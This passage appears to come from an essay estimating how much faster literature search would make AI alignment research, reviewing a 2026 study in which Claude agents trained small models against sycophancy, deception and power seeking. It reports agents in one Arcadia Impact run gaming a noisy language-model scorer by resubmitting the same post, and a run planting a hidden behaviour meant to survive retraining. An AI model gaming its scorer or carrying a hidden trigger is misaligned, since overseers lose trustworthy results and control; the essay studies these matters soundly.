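Researchers who already consult a model every day could make a first measurement with little effort. For a month, they could log each question, whether the answer was right, how long they took to check it, and how long they think they would have searched without the model. Their estimates would be rough, as Gowers's was, but the log would at least include failed searches, which people tend to forget.

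Duplication would take more work to measure. Experts could choose 100 research posts at random and search thoroughly for earlier versions of each main result, including in other fields. They would miss some, so their count would be a minimum, but even that would be useful because nobody has a figure for duplication in alignment research.

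## Alignment: a test of automated researchers without a literature review

One study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), tested AI agents, but not people, on an alignment problem with and without a literature review. It came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. The agents achieved 29.4% of the possible improvement with the review and 20.7% without it. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference could easily be luck.

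### How the agents work

The comparison is a small part of a study of whether agents can fix common alignment failures by themselves. Chen and colleagues chose ten widely studied failures, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's stated belief instead of sticking to the truth). For each failure, they picked a small open model, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, that had plenty of room to improve. The agents had to find a way to train the model to reduce the failure.

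Each run starts with a literature review. Four "librarian" agents search the web, read papers and write a shared survey of methods. One covers safety training in general, another the failure in question, another its causes and how to measure it, and the last recent related work. Then five automated alignment researchers, all running Claude Opus 4.8, work in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one repeats these steps:

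1. It reads the survey and the scores of earlier attempts, searches the web again and ranks a few possible methods.
2. It writes up its first choice as a short paper with at least five references, before it knows the result.
3. Another model checks the code and rejects any method that trains on test questions or copies answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
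5. A separate program scores the trained model, and the agent posts the result to a forum that all five agents can read.

### Headroom closed

The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves. Each benchmark, or standard test, has a maximum of 1. If the untrained model scores *b* and the trained model scores *x*, then

headroom closed = (*x* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

For example, on one test of whether a model sticks to its source document, the untrained model scores 0.577. A method that raised this to 0.70 would gain 0.123 out of a possible 0.423, or 29% of the headroom.

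Each failure has three to five benchmarks, and the overall score is the geometric mean of their results. For three benchmarks, this is the cube root of the three results multiplied together. One weak result lowers the score sharply, and a benchmark that doesn't improve makes it zero. The best method in the main sycophancy run closed 68% of the headroom on one benchmark and 33% on another, but its overall score was only 26%, which implies about 8% on the third. That 26% was the lowest final score of the ten failures, and the highest was 96%, for reward hacking, where a model exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants.

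A method also has to pass a check on maths, general knowledge and following instructions, but the check catches only large losses. The winning methods for all ten failures passed even though they made the models somewhat worse at following instructions, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 points.

### What a survey entry contains

Each entry in the librarians' survey is a short guide to reproducing one method. It gives the method's name, the problem it addresses, the main idea, and when the method is likely to help or fail. It then states what the training should optimise and gives a step-by-step recipe with the necessary settings.

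Researcher agents can also add to the survey during a run. One agent working on sycophancy added an entry about how safety training can cause a model to lose general skills while it learns the new behaviour. In the method the entry describes, the agent first freezes a copy of the original model and then writes each question in two versions, one neutral and one in which the user pushes for a particular answer. The model in training answers the version with pressure, and training moves its answers towards those the frozen copy gives to the neutral version. The entry also gives the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, and the reasons the method should suit a model of about 2 billion parameters whose general skills are at risk.

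Writing such an entry is still literature retrieval, but it also saves researchers some of the work they would do after finding the paper. A tool that returns a list of titles might therefore help much less than this survey did.

The librarians search the web, so they can find forum posts as well as papers. Some of the reward-hacking benchmarks come from a 2024 post on the Alignment Forum, but Chen and colleagues don't say how much forum literature the surveys included.

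### Removing the review

To find out which parts of the system mattered, Chen and colleagues ran an ablation on sycophancy, removing one or two parts at a time. They recorded the best score among the first 150 scored attempts.

| Literature review | Internet | Results forum | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 23.3% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 17.1% |
| No | No | Yes | 20.7% |
| Cached | No | Yes | 29.4% |

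A cached review is one that the librarians finished before the run started, so the agents could read it without going online.

The last two rows differ only in the review, so they give the fair comparison. The agents scored 29.4% with the review and 20.7% without it, a gap of 8.7 points. If the gap is real, the review let the agents close about 1.4 times as much of the headroom. The full system, at 23.3%, scored 2.6 points above the run without a review, but it also had internet access, so that gap mixes two changes. No run had internet access without the review, so the two effects can't be separated for the full system.

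The ordering of the conditions may not be real, because Chen and colleagues ran each condition once, and when they repeated a condition, the results differed by more than the gaps in the table. They call the ordering suggestive. Another reason for doubt is that the agents with a cached review and no internet beat the full system by 6.1 points, although the full system also had a review.

Taken at face value, this means internet access made the agents worse. An earlier study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026), offers a possible explanation. Its agents shared findings and did best when each had a full local copy of them to browse, because keyword searches returned only what the agents already knew to ask for. Similarly, a finished review might be more useful than repeated web searches. Luck is a simpler explanation, though, and if it can produce a 6.1-point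 difference in an unexpected direction, it can also produce much of an 8.7-point difference in the expected direction.

A proper test would not be very expensive. Assuming the scores of repeated runs have a standard deviation of 9 points, 17 runs with the review and 17 without would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 8.7 points. Each researcher agent costs roughly $4 an hour in model fees, so five of them cost at most $960 over 48 hours. All 34 runs would come to about $33,000, plus the cost of the librarians and the chips.

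The agents reached 20.7% even without a literature review or internet access. Like the research agents in machine learning, they had learned many published methods in training. The ablation therefore compares agents that have a fresh summary of the literature with agents that rely on what they remember from training.

### Quality after 150 attempts

The ablation compares scores after a fixed number of attempts, so it doesn't measure time saved. To calculate the speed-up, one would need to know on which attempt the run with the review first passed 20.7%, the final score of the run without it. If that was attempt 50, the agents with the review needed a third as many attempts as those without it. Chen and colleagues plot the best score after each attempt but don't report when the run with the review passed 20.7%. With only one run per condition, the calculated speed-up would depend heavily on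 a single lucky attempt.

Faster searching could not have shortened these runs much, because training alone comes to 15 hours per agent (150 attempts at 30 minutes each, shared among five agents), not counting scoring. If the review helped, it did so by giving the agents better methods to start from.

The choice of method seems to matter a great deal. In a separate set of sycophancy runs, Chen and colleagues restricted which methods the agents could try. Agents limited to plain fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, reached 2.9% after 150 attempts, even though they could build any training data they liked. When Chen and colleagues also allowed self-distillation, in which a frozen copy of the model guides the training, the score rose to 16.5%. These were also single runs, so the exact figures are uncertain.

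### Most methods followed one published technique

On sycophancy, 98% of the methods that the agents proposed trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a published technique that follows a 2023 paper by Jerry Wei and colleagues. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Chen and colleagues attribute both patterns to the dominant literature on each failure. On two of the ten failures, though, the agents switched techniques partway through because another one scored better.

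The review may not have caused this convergence. Claude probably learned about the same popular techniques in training, and Chen and colleagues don't report whether the agents without a review converged less.

The published technique also needed a lot of adjustment. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) trained a different small model on the sycophancy data from Wei's paper, and it became more sycophantic. They were comparing that data with data from their own system and used settings tuned for their own data, so other settings might have worked better. The agents in the August study spent many attempts refining the technique. According to Anthropic, they made the training examples cleaner by adjusting the model's internal activity to steer it away from sycophancy while it wrote them.

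Starting from human ideas didn't help. Chen and colleagues gave the agents an experienced researcher's idea in 30 runs and let them choose their own direction in another 30. The scores were similar. Both groups read the same literature first, so the experiment compares who should set the direction and doesn't test whether human ideas are useful at all. For jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, Chen and colleagues also gave five agents five different human ideas. The search was broader at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 attempts and the final scores were no better.

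Wen and colleagues had found the opposite in April. Nine agents with distinct research directions improved faster and finished higher than nine without. The two studies used different problems and different kinds of guidance. The April agents got vague directions and worked out the details themselves, while the August agents got specific ideas. When Wen and colleagues tried specific ideas that Claude had written in advance, the results were much worse. If the kind of guidance explains the difference between the studies, a survey that covers several broad approaches may be more useful than one that leads every agent to the same specific method, though nobody has tested this.

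Chen and colleagues also tried forcing the agents away from the standard methods. In two runs, the agents could test an idea only if a judge model rated it surprising enough. The winning methods were then more novel than the human proposals, at least according to AI judges, but the results were mixed:

| Failure | Headroom closed, normal run | Headroom closed, novelty required | Behaviour in a separate audit |
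|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 23% | 34% | Worse than the normal run's method |
| Power seeking | 41% | 41% | Much safer than the normal run's method |

In the audit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 invents new scenarios, holds conversations with the trained model and rates its worst behaviour. The novel sycophancy method scored 11 points higher on the benchmarks, but in the audit it was only slightly better than no training. The agents' 8.7-point gain with a literature review was measured on the same sycophancy benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues report no audit of those methods. So even if the gain is real, the methods may not make the model noticeably less sycophantic.

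### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea and could use AI assistants to search for papers, but the idea had to be their own. They submitted 30 written proposals covering seven of the failures, and Chen and colleagues implemented and scored the proposals.

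On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human proposal. For sycophancy, the best human proposal closed 12% of the headroom, compared with 26% for the agents. A team of five agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human proposal.

However, the human researchers never saw a score and could not revise their proposals. An untested idea can easily score zero, because failing to improve one benchmark is enough. On three of the seven failures, no human proposal both passed the capability check and scored above zero. The agents often needed hours to overtake the best human idea, which suggests their own first attempts were usually no better. The agents' final figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so some of it is luck. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They also point out that researchers at leading AI companies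 might have produced stronger ideas.

Anthropic's summary of the study makes the gap look larger than it is. On deception, it compares 85% for the agents with 20% for the researchers, but the 85% is the average of the best methods from several runs, while the 20% is the average of all six human proposals. When Anthropic compares the best method with the best proposal, the agents' score is only 20% higher.

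Both sides could search the literature, so the comparison can't show what searching contributed. The ability to test and revise probably explains much of the gap. On deception, the best human proposal and the agents' best method shared the core idea of training the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as without it. Their write-ups cite two of the same papers.

### Questions without a benchmark

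Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to failures that a benchmark or an automated audit can measure. Their agents could try a recipe from the survey and know within hours whether it worked. If the survey described a method wrongly or recommended an unsuitable one, the score would show it. Without a benchmark, such a mistake could affect all the work that follows. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that research on hard-to-check alignment questions will contain systematic errors that nobody detects.

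The survey also depended on published methods, which the librarians could find because all ten failures had attracted plenty of research. Someone looking for the right definition of a concept in agent foundations may find related ideas but no procedure to copy.

Agents may not use the literature when they have no good measure of success. *automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three runs at the research organisation Arcadia Impact. In one, the agents had to write a blog post presenting evidence they had collected that Claude's opinions are spreading among AI safety researchers, and a language model scored the post. After about 150 submissions the post had hardly changed. The agents had decided the scores were noisy, so they kept resubmitting the same text, hoping for a higher score. In a repeat of the run, one agent began collecting data from the Alignment Forum after a restart,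 but went back to trying to raise its score when it lost first place. The task was mostly to gather existing evidence, so a literature search should have helped a lot, but the agents mostly didn't do one. Arcadia had fixed the conclusion in advance, which may have encouraged the agents to cheat.

Arcadia considers another of the three runs by far the most successful, even though its score quickly stopped being useful. The agents had to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive further training, and they reached the maximum score almost immediately. They then designed harder tests and used those to improve their methods. However, they could still measure what they were trying to achieve, which is often impossible in conceptual work.

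A literature review might also be more useful on harder problems than it was on sycophancy. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only when a model works on a task for days, which would make each experiment much slower. An agent with 150 attempts can start with a poor method and find a better one by trial and error, but with only five attempts it depends much more on its first choice. A good review could then save it a lot of time if somebody has already published a method that works.

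## Would alignment gain more or less than established sciences?

In the cases above, the time saved by a faster search depended mainly on five things: whether the answer was likely to have been written down, whether the question was precise enough for researchers to recognise an answer, whether indexes covered the literature, how much work it took to check the results, and how much research remained afterwards. Alignment needs two rows in the comparison because training a small model to score better on a sycophancy test has little in common with working out what "deception" should mean.

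| Case | Answer in writing? | Precise question? | Literature indexed? | Cost of checking | Cycle left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problems | Fairly often | Usually | Papers yes, remarks inside them hardly | Hours of an expert's time | Almost nothing if a solution turns up |
| Systematic reviews | Yes, spread over many trials | Yes, in the protocol | Well, but partly behind subscriptions | Days or weeks of reading | Peer review, then guidelines or trials |
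| Drug hypotheses | In pieces | Partly | Well | Laboratory tests, then clinical trials | Nearly everything |
| Lawsuits | Yes | Yes, in the written request | Fully, in a closed collection | Under two minutes a document | 95% or more |
| Machine-learning experiments | Often a better method | Yes, a score | Mostly | Minutes to hours of computing | Most of it |
| Alignment with a benchmark | Often a usable method | Yes, a score | Mostly | Minutes to hours of computing | Most of it |
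| Conceptual alignment | Related ideas more than answers | Seldom | Patchily, comments worst of all | Open-ended expert judgement | Nearly everything |

The last column matters most. Lawsuits do well on the other four features, but even instant document review would shorten the median case by less than 5%. A search can finish the whole job only for the Erdős problems, and only when somebody has already published a solution.

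Alignment work with a benchmark resembles ordinary machine learning in every column, so it should gain about as much. Conceptual alignment work ranks at or near the bottom in all five columns. Better search could fix only one of these weaknesses, poor indexing, and people disagree about how much that would help.

### Why the gain might be larger

Search probably misses more in alignment than in other fields, and it misses a lot even in well-indexed ones. *INSPIRE* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave search agents 476 open research problems in computer science, each made by taking a paper and removing its solution. The agent could search only work that had appeared at least three months before the source paper, and it could submit up to ten papers. *INSPIRE* then compared these with the earlier work that the source paper had built on.

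The best model, Claude Opus 5, found at least one of the right papers for 72.3% of the problems, but on average it found only 21.5% of the right papers. The biggest losses came at the start, because many useful papers never appeared in any search result. Ding and colleagues point out that a useful method may not share the problem's vocabulary. Searching more didn't necessarily help, since Gemini 3.5 Flash scored about half as well as Opus 5 despite making 35 calls per problem to Opus 5's 21.

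The 21.5% figure somewhat understates the agent's performance, because an agent gets no credit for papers that would have led to a different solution. Still, recall is probably lower in alignment, where the search also has to cover posts and comments. Better training can help. When Ding and colleagues trained a small model on examples of good searches, its score on new problems rose from 0.08 to 0.17 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

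Unsettled terms add to the problem. *Results from a survey on tool use and workflows in alignment* summarises answers that 22 researchers gave in 2022. One of them wanted a way to find out whether someone had already had the same idea "with different names for everything", and thought this would probably save a lot of time. That is only one person's guess, but it is unusually direct testimony that alignment researchers lose time by duplicating each other's thinking.

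Alignment also has many newcomers, who have the most reading to do. If we assume that the field grows by 20% a year and nobody leaves, about 31% of its researchers arrived in the past two years. However, newcomers already have Arb Research's yearly review, which is partly meant to help them learn the field. Its team spent about two hours on each entry, so a search tool has to improve on a fairly good guide.

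Alignment may gain most from searching the literature of other fields. Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute give an example in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*. To judge whether a new AI system is safe, researchers must combine many findings that may share the same mistake. Forecasters have a similar problem, and so do engineers who write safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe to use. In 2020 two safety engineers proposed mapping such dependencies with Bayesian belief networks, diagrams of how uncertainty about one claim affects another. A literature search could find this method, though someone would still have to adapt it to AI.

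Economics, philosophy and control theory may contain methods similar to those used in alignment research, but under unfamiliar names. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that language models could help outsiders understand a discipline's jargon, but leaves testing this to future research.

Alignment researchers have fewer unavoidable delays than medical researchers. They can publish a forum post without months of peer review, and most of their experiments don't need patients or growing cells. Saving an hour on reading is therefore more likely to get them a result sooner.

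### Why it might be smaller

A search saves the most time when it finds a settled answer, and alignment has few of those. In an April 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that the field is young and that people disagree about which of its existing work is good. If two experts disagree about whether a post solves a problem, a researcher who finds the post still has work to do.

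Checking a post is also harder than checking a paper. Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work directly and evaluating the process that produced it. To judge a string theory textbook, for example, you can learn string theory, or look at the reputations of the professors who wrote it and at who reviewed it. Peer review gives readers some evidence about the process behind a paper. A forum post usually has only the author's name, karma and comments, so readers have to rely more on evaluating the content directly.

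Experts in a small field may already know most of what a search would find. One person in the 2022 survey skipped most of the Alignment Forum and followed a few people they knew. Another got little out of reading unless they had already been thinking about the topic. But the Erdős problems show that specialists can overlook a published answer for decades, and some people who built alignment search tools didn't know about the others' tools. Experts probably know the work closest to their own but much less of the related work around it, and a search would help them find that related work.

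Models may also have learned much of the literature in training. The agents that fixed sycophancy fairly well without a review seem to have done so. It is unclear whether this makes retrieval less useful over time. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) had ten open models propose 45,000 machine learning research ideas, either from the topic alone or with the titles and abstracts of eight recent papers. Seeing the papers made only a modest difference to the quality of the ideas on average.

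Models from 2025 wrote slightly more varied ideas with papers than without them, but their 2026 successors wrote slightly less varied ones. The quality advantage of ideas written with papers grew by about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, mostly because the newer models' ideas without papers were worse. Another model scored the ideas, and its quality scores agreed only weakly with human ratings. The results don't show that newer models can do without the literature.

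### What else slows alignment research

Several people who have considered how to automate alignment research think the main delay is something other than finding papers. If they are right, faster search could still help, but only to a limited extent.

David Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, divides the work into four kinds:

- **Specified execution**, such as running an experiment with known settings.
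- **Open-ended technical work**, such as designing a new test for a known behaviour.
- **Formalisation**, which turns a vague worry into a precise question. An example is defining "deceptive alignment" so exactly that someone could write a test for it and trust the test.
- **Strategic judgement** about which research directions matter.

In March 2026, Africa expected AI to take over nearly all execution of specified tasks within 6 to 12 months. He thought most of his team's research programmes were stuck at formalisation, and three of the five were explicitly described as not having found the right precise questions. He expected using AI as a brainstorming partner to improve formalisation roughly twofold, but he expected no leap within 18 months. He expected AI to take over strategic judgement last.

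Mathematics supports the point about formalisation. Most of Aletheia's technically correct answers were to questions Erdős hadn't meant to ask, even though his problems are far more precise than most questions in alignment. The evidence on execution is mixed. Claude Fable 5 couldn't match a published training method even when given the full paper. But the hundreds of proofs that OpenAI released in October suggest that Africa was too cautious in thinking that mathematical theory might be automated 6 to 12 months later than empirical machine learning.

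Doubling the speed of formalisation would save more time than most searches. If formalisation takes 40% of a project, the whole cycle would run 1.25 times as fast. Some of that gain could come from retrieval, since other fields have already tried to define concepts such as agency and deception. Researchers would still have to choose the definition that captures the actual worry, and Africa doesn't expect AI to replace people in that step soon. He admits that there is little quantitative evidence on formalisation.

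Carlsmith considers evaluation the most important barrier. If people can tell good research from bad, they can use those judgments to train AI systems and improve them by trial and error. He is fairly optimistic about work that experiments or formal methods can check, which includes much of alignment. He worries more about conceptual research, which people may only be able to check by thinking about it.

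The cases mostly fit this. Agents made steady progress on tasks with a score, and they kept resubmitting the same blog post when they thought the score was noise. Mathematics fits less well. People and computers can check a proof very reliably, yet DeepMind's experts found that checking whether a solution had already been published took longest. So literature search can be what slows people down even in a field where they can evaluate correctness well.

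Bowkis and colleagues discuss what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear success criteria and which people systematically misjudge. Examples include deciding what a test on today's models implies about a future system and combining evidence whose errors are correlated.

To see why the second task matters, suppose there is a 50% chance that a new model is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. Ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, together they lower the chance of scheming to about 0.1%. If all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption, they may provide little more evidence than one paper, which would lower the chance only to about 33%. A tool that quickly finds ten papers in agreement could make people overconfident unless it also shows what the papers have in common.

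Errors can go unnoticed even in easy tasks. In the Redgrave study, the human team's quality check missed the team's errors because the check relied on the same faulty labels. The errors were found only when an independent expert examined a random sample. Alignment researchers often can't run a similar check, because it isn't safe to deploy a powerful model just to see whether it misbehaves.

Bowkis and colleagues also point out that entire scientific fields have been wrong. In the 19th century, most physicists accepted that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. A perfect literature search in 1880 would have found wide and confident support for this false theory.

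*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that structural barriers are the main limit on alignment research and that progress depends on building institutional capacity. It criticises the view that AI capability limits alignment research, and that alignment progress will therefore speed up as AI progress does. Some forecasters who hold this view expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

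Medicine and law fit this argument well. Norwegian review teams with faster screening tools took about as long as teams without them, and courts follow their own schedules however quickly lawyers read. The Erdős problems are a counterexample, because one mathematician's website and a loose group of volunteers were enough to put new search tools to use within months. Alignment's forums are more like that website than like Cochrane. But outside researchers need a company's permission, and often its computers, to experiment on its newest model.

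### Estimates for three kinds of work

The 2022 survey has the most direct data on how alignment researchers spend their time. As a group, the respondents spent most of it reading, discussing ideas, writing and brainstorming, but only a few gave percentages. One who ran reinforcement learning experiments spent 20% of their time reading, 15% developing ideas and 50% programming. An interpretability researcher spent 70% to 75% of their interpretability time coding. Another respondent spent about 10% of their time reading, and one spent 60% thinking alone.

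These are a handful of guesses from four years ago, so the shares in the estimates below are assumptions. For the first two kinds of work, the estimates assume that half of the reading is retrieval and that the other half, careful reading, gets no faster. That gives a literature share *s* of 10% for experiments with a benchmark and 5% for conceptual work. For imports from other fields, where someone has to find out what economists or control theorists already know, the estimates use 40%, which is not based on any data.

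The speed-up formula covers only faster searching, so the estimates add a term for searches that change the plan. Let *q* be the chance that a better search finds a method or an answer that the researcher would otherwise have missed, and let *w* be the share of the remaining work that this saves. Then, with the old cycle as 1:

average new cycle = *s*/*k* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *qw*)

| Kind of work | *s* | *k* | Speed-up from faster search alone | *q* | *w* | Speed-up with changed plans |
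|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments with a benchmark | 10% | 5 | 1.09 | 30% | 30% | 1.19 |
| Conceptual work | 5% | 3 | 1.03 | 10% | 50% | 1.09 |
| Imports from other fields | 40% | 4 | 1.43 | 20% | 50% | 1.56 |

Conceptual work has the lowest *k* because posts take longer to check, and the lowest *q* because there are fewer answers to find. The result for imports depends heavily on the assumed 40% share. At 20%, the speed-ups fall to 1.18 and 1.30.

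If alignment researchers spend 60% of their time on experiments with a benchmark, 30% on conceptual work and 10% on imports, faster search alone would make the whole field about 1.10 times as fast. That is in the middle of the range for ordinary research projects, so alignment would gain about as much as an established science. Including changed plans raises the figure to about 1.19. The best way to raise it more would be to attempt more imports, but few researchers have time for them while each import starts with months of reading in an unfamiliar field.

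Coding agents have probably changed these shares since 2022, and better search saves a larger share of a project's time when the other steps are faster. If the reinforcement-learning researcher now programs five times as fast, a project that used to take 100 hours takes 60, and the 20 hours of reading rise from a fifth of the project to a third. If half of that reading is retrieval, making retrieval five times faster now speeds up the whole project by a factor of 1.15 instead of 1.09.

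Quick experiments have the opposite effect, because an agent that can test many ideas has less need to find the right one in advance by reading. In a separate test by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 in about 60 hours. The best set raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version.

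Any speed-up may also overstate the gain in useful research. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, surveyed 349 technical workers, more than half of them researchers, academics or doctoral students. The median respondent said AI made their tasks three times as fast, but the median reported gain in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. One likely reason is that people take on unimportant tasks because AI has made them quick. With literature search, this could mean reading reports on questions that didn't need answering. Even these lower figures may be too high, because people in an earlier METR study overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average.

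### Could AI search narrow the field?

If everyone uses similar tools to find relevant papers, they may all end up working on the same things. The best-known evidence of such narrowing comes from Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which *Nature* later accepted. They used a language model to identify the roughly 311,000 papers that used AI among 41.3 million in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They then turned the papers into vectors and measured how wide an area a random batch covered.

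Batches of papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than batches of other papers, and follow-on engagement between scientists was 22% lower. Scientists who used AI also published about three times as many papers as others. Hao and colleagues found that AI work was concentrated in areas with plenty of data, while a topic's earlier impact and funding made almost no difference.

This is weak evidence about literature search, because the most common AI methods in these papers were data-analysis tools, such as support vector machines and neural networks. The study also left out computer science and mathematics. AI tools for doing science don't always narrow it, either. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that after AlphaFold's release, basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15% to 40% relative to research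 on other proteins. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that papers using AI score higher on novelty, though this depends on how they use it.

Studies of AI-assisted search mostly suggest that it broadens what people read. Kusumegi and colleagues looked at which arXiv papers people opened after Microsoft added GPT-4 to its Bing search engine in February 2023. Compared with people who came from Google, Bing users opened 26.3% more books, along with slightly newer and less-cited papers. Authors' citations shifted in the same direction after they started using language models, although the study can't prove that the models caused this. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) also finds longer and more varied reference lists in papers written with AI help, but notes that some of the extra citations may have little to do with the argument.

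The experiment by Wang and colleagues may explain how search can both narrow and broaden research. Ideas that a model generated from the same eight papers were 6% to 18% less varied than ideas it generated without any papers. But when Wang and colleagues pooled ideas from different sets of papers, four of the five ways of choosing papers produced 10% to 18% more variety than using no papers. The fifth, which followed chains of citations, picked similar papers each time and made almost no difference. In about four-fifths of the ideas, one or two of the eight papers had the strongest influence on every part.

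Literature search could easily narrow alignment research, because the field is small and a few tools may supply most of its reading. The agents that worked on sycophancy shared one survey and nearly all followed the same published technique, though they might have done so without it. Giving each agent or research group a different selection of papers would be an easy precaution.

### Capabilities research would speed up too

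Most papers useful for making models safer are in the same databases as papers useful for making them more powerful. Paper Lantern's agent, for example, used its two million papers to train a better language model. A respondent to the 2022 survey doubted that tools for understanding large literatures would help alignment as much as "other neutral or harmful research". The people who ran the survey took this risk seriously enough to plan to keep such tools private.

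If literature search speeds up safety and capabilities research equally, it helps safety less than the speed-up suggests, because the AI systems that need the safety methods also arrive sooner. Suppose a safety method needs six more years of research at the current pace, and the systems that require it are five years away. If search makes both kinds of research 1.2 times as fast, the method takes five years and the systems arrive in four years and two months, so the method is ten months late instead of twelve.

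Literature search may not speed up alignment and capabilities research equally. Bowkis and colleagues argue that capabilities researchers usually get quick, clear feedback, because they can run a benchmark and see whether the model improved. They can therefore use a newly found method straight away. Chen and colleagues also expect alignment to improve more slowly than capability if serious failures appear only when models work for days. But AI companies keep many of their methods secret, so capabilities researchers can't find everything through a search. Literature search also doesn't shorten large training runs.

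Who gains from a search tool also depends on what it covers. Better search of machine-learning papers helps both alignment and capabilities research, and companies already sell it. An index of forum posts, comments and older conceptual work would mostly help alignment researchers, since someone trying to make a model more powerful has little use for a ten-year-old argument about corrigibility, the property of accepting correction from people. Indexing that literature is therefore the better choice for anyone who wants to speed up alignment without speeding up capabilities.
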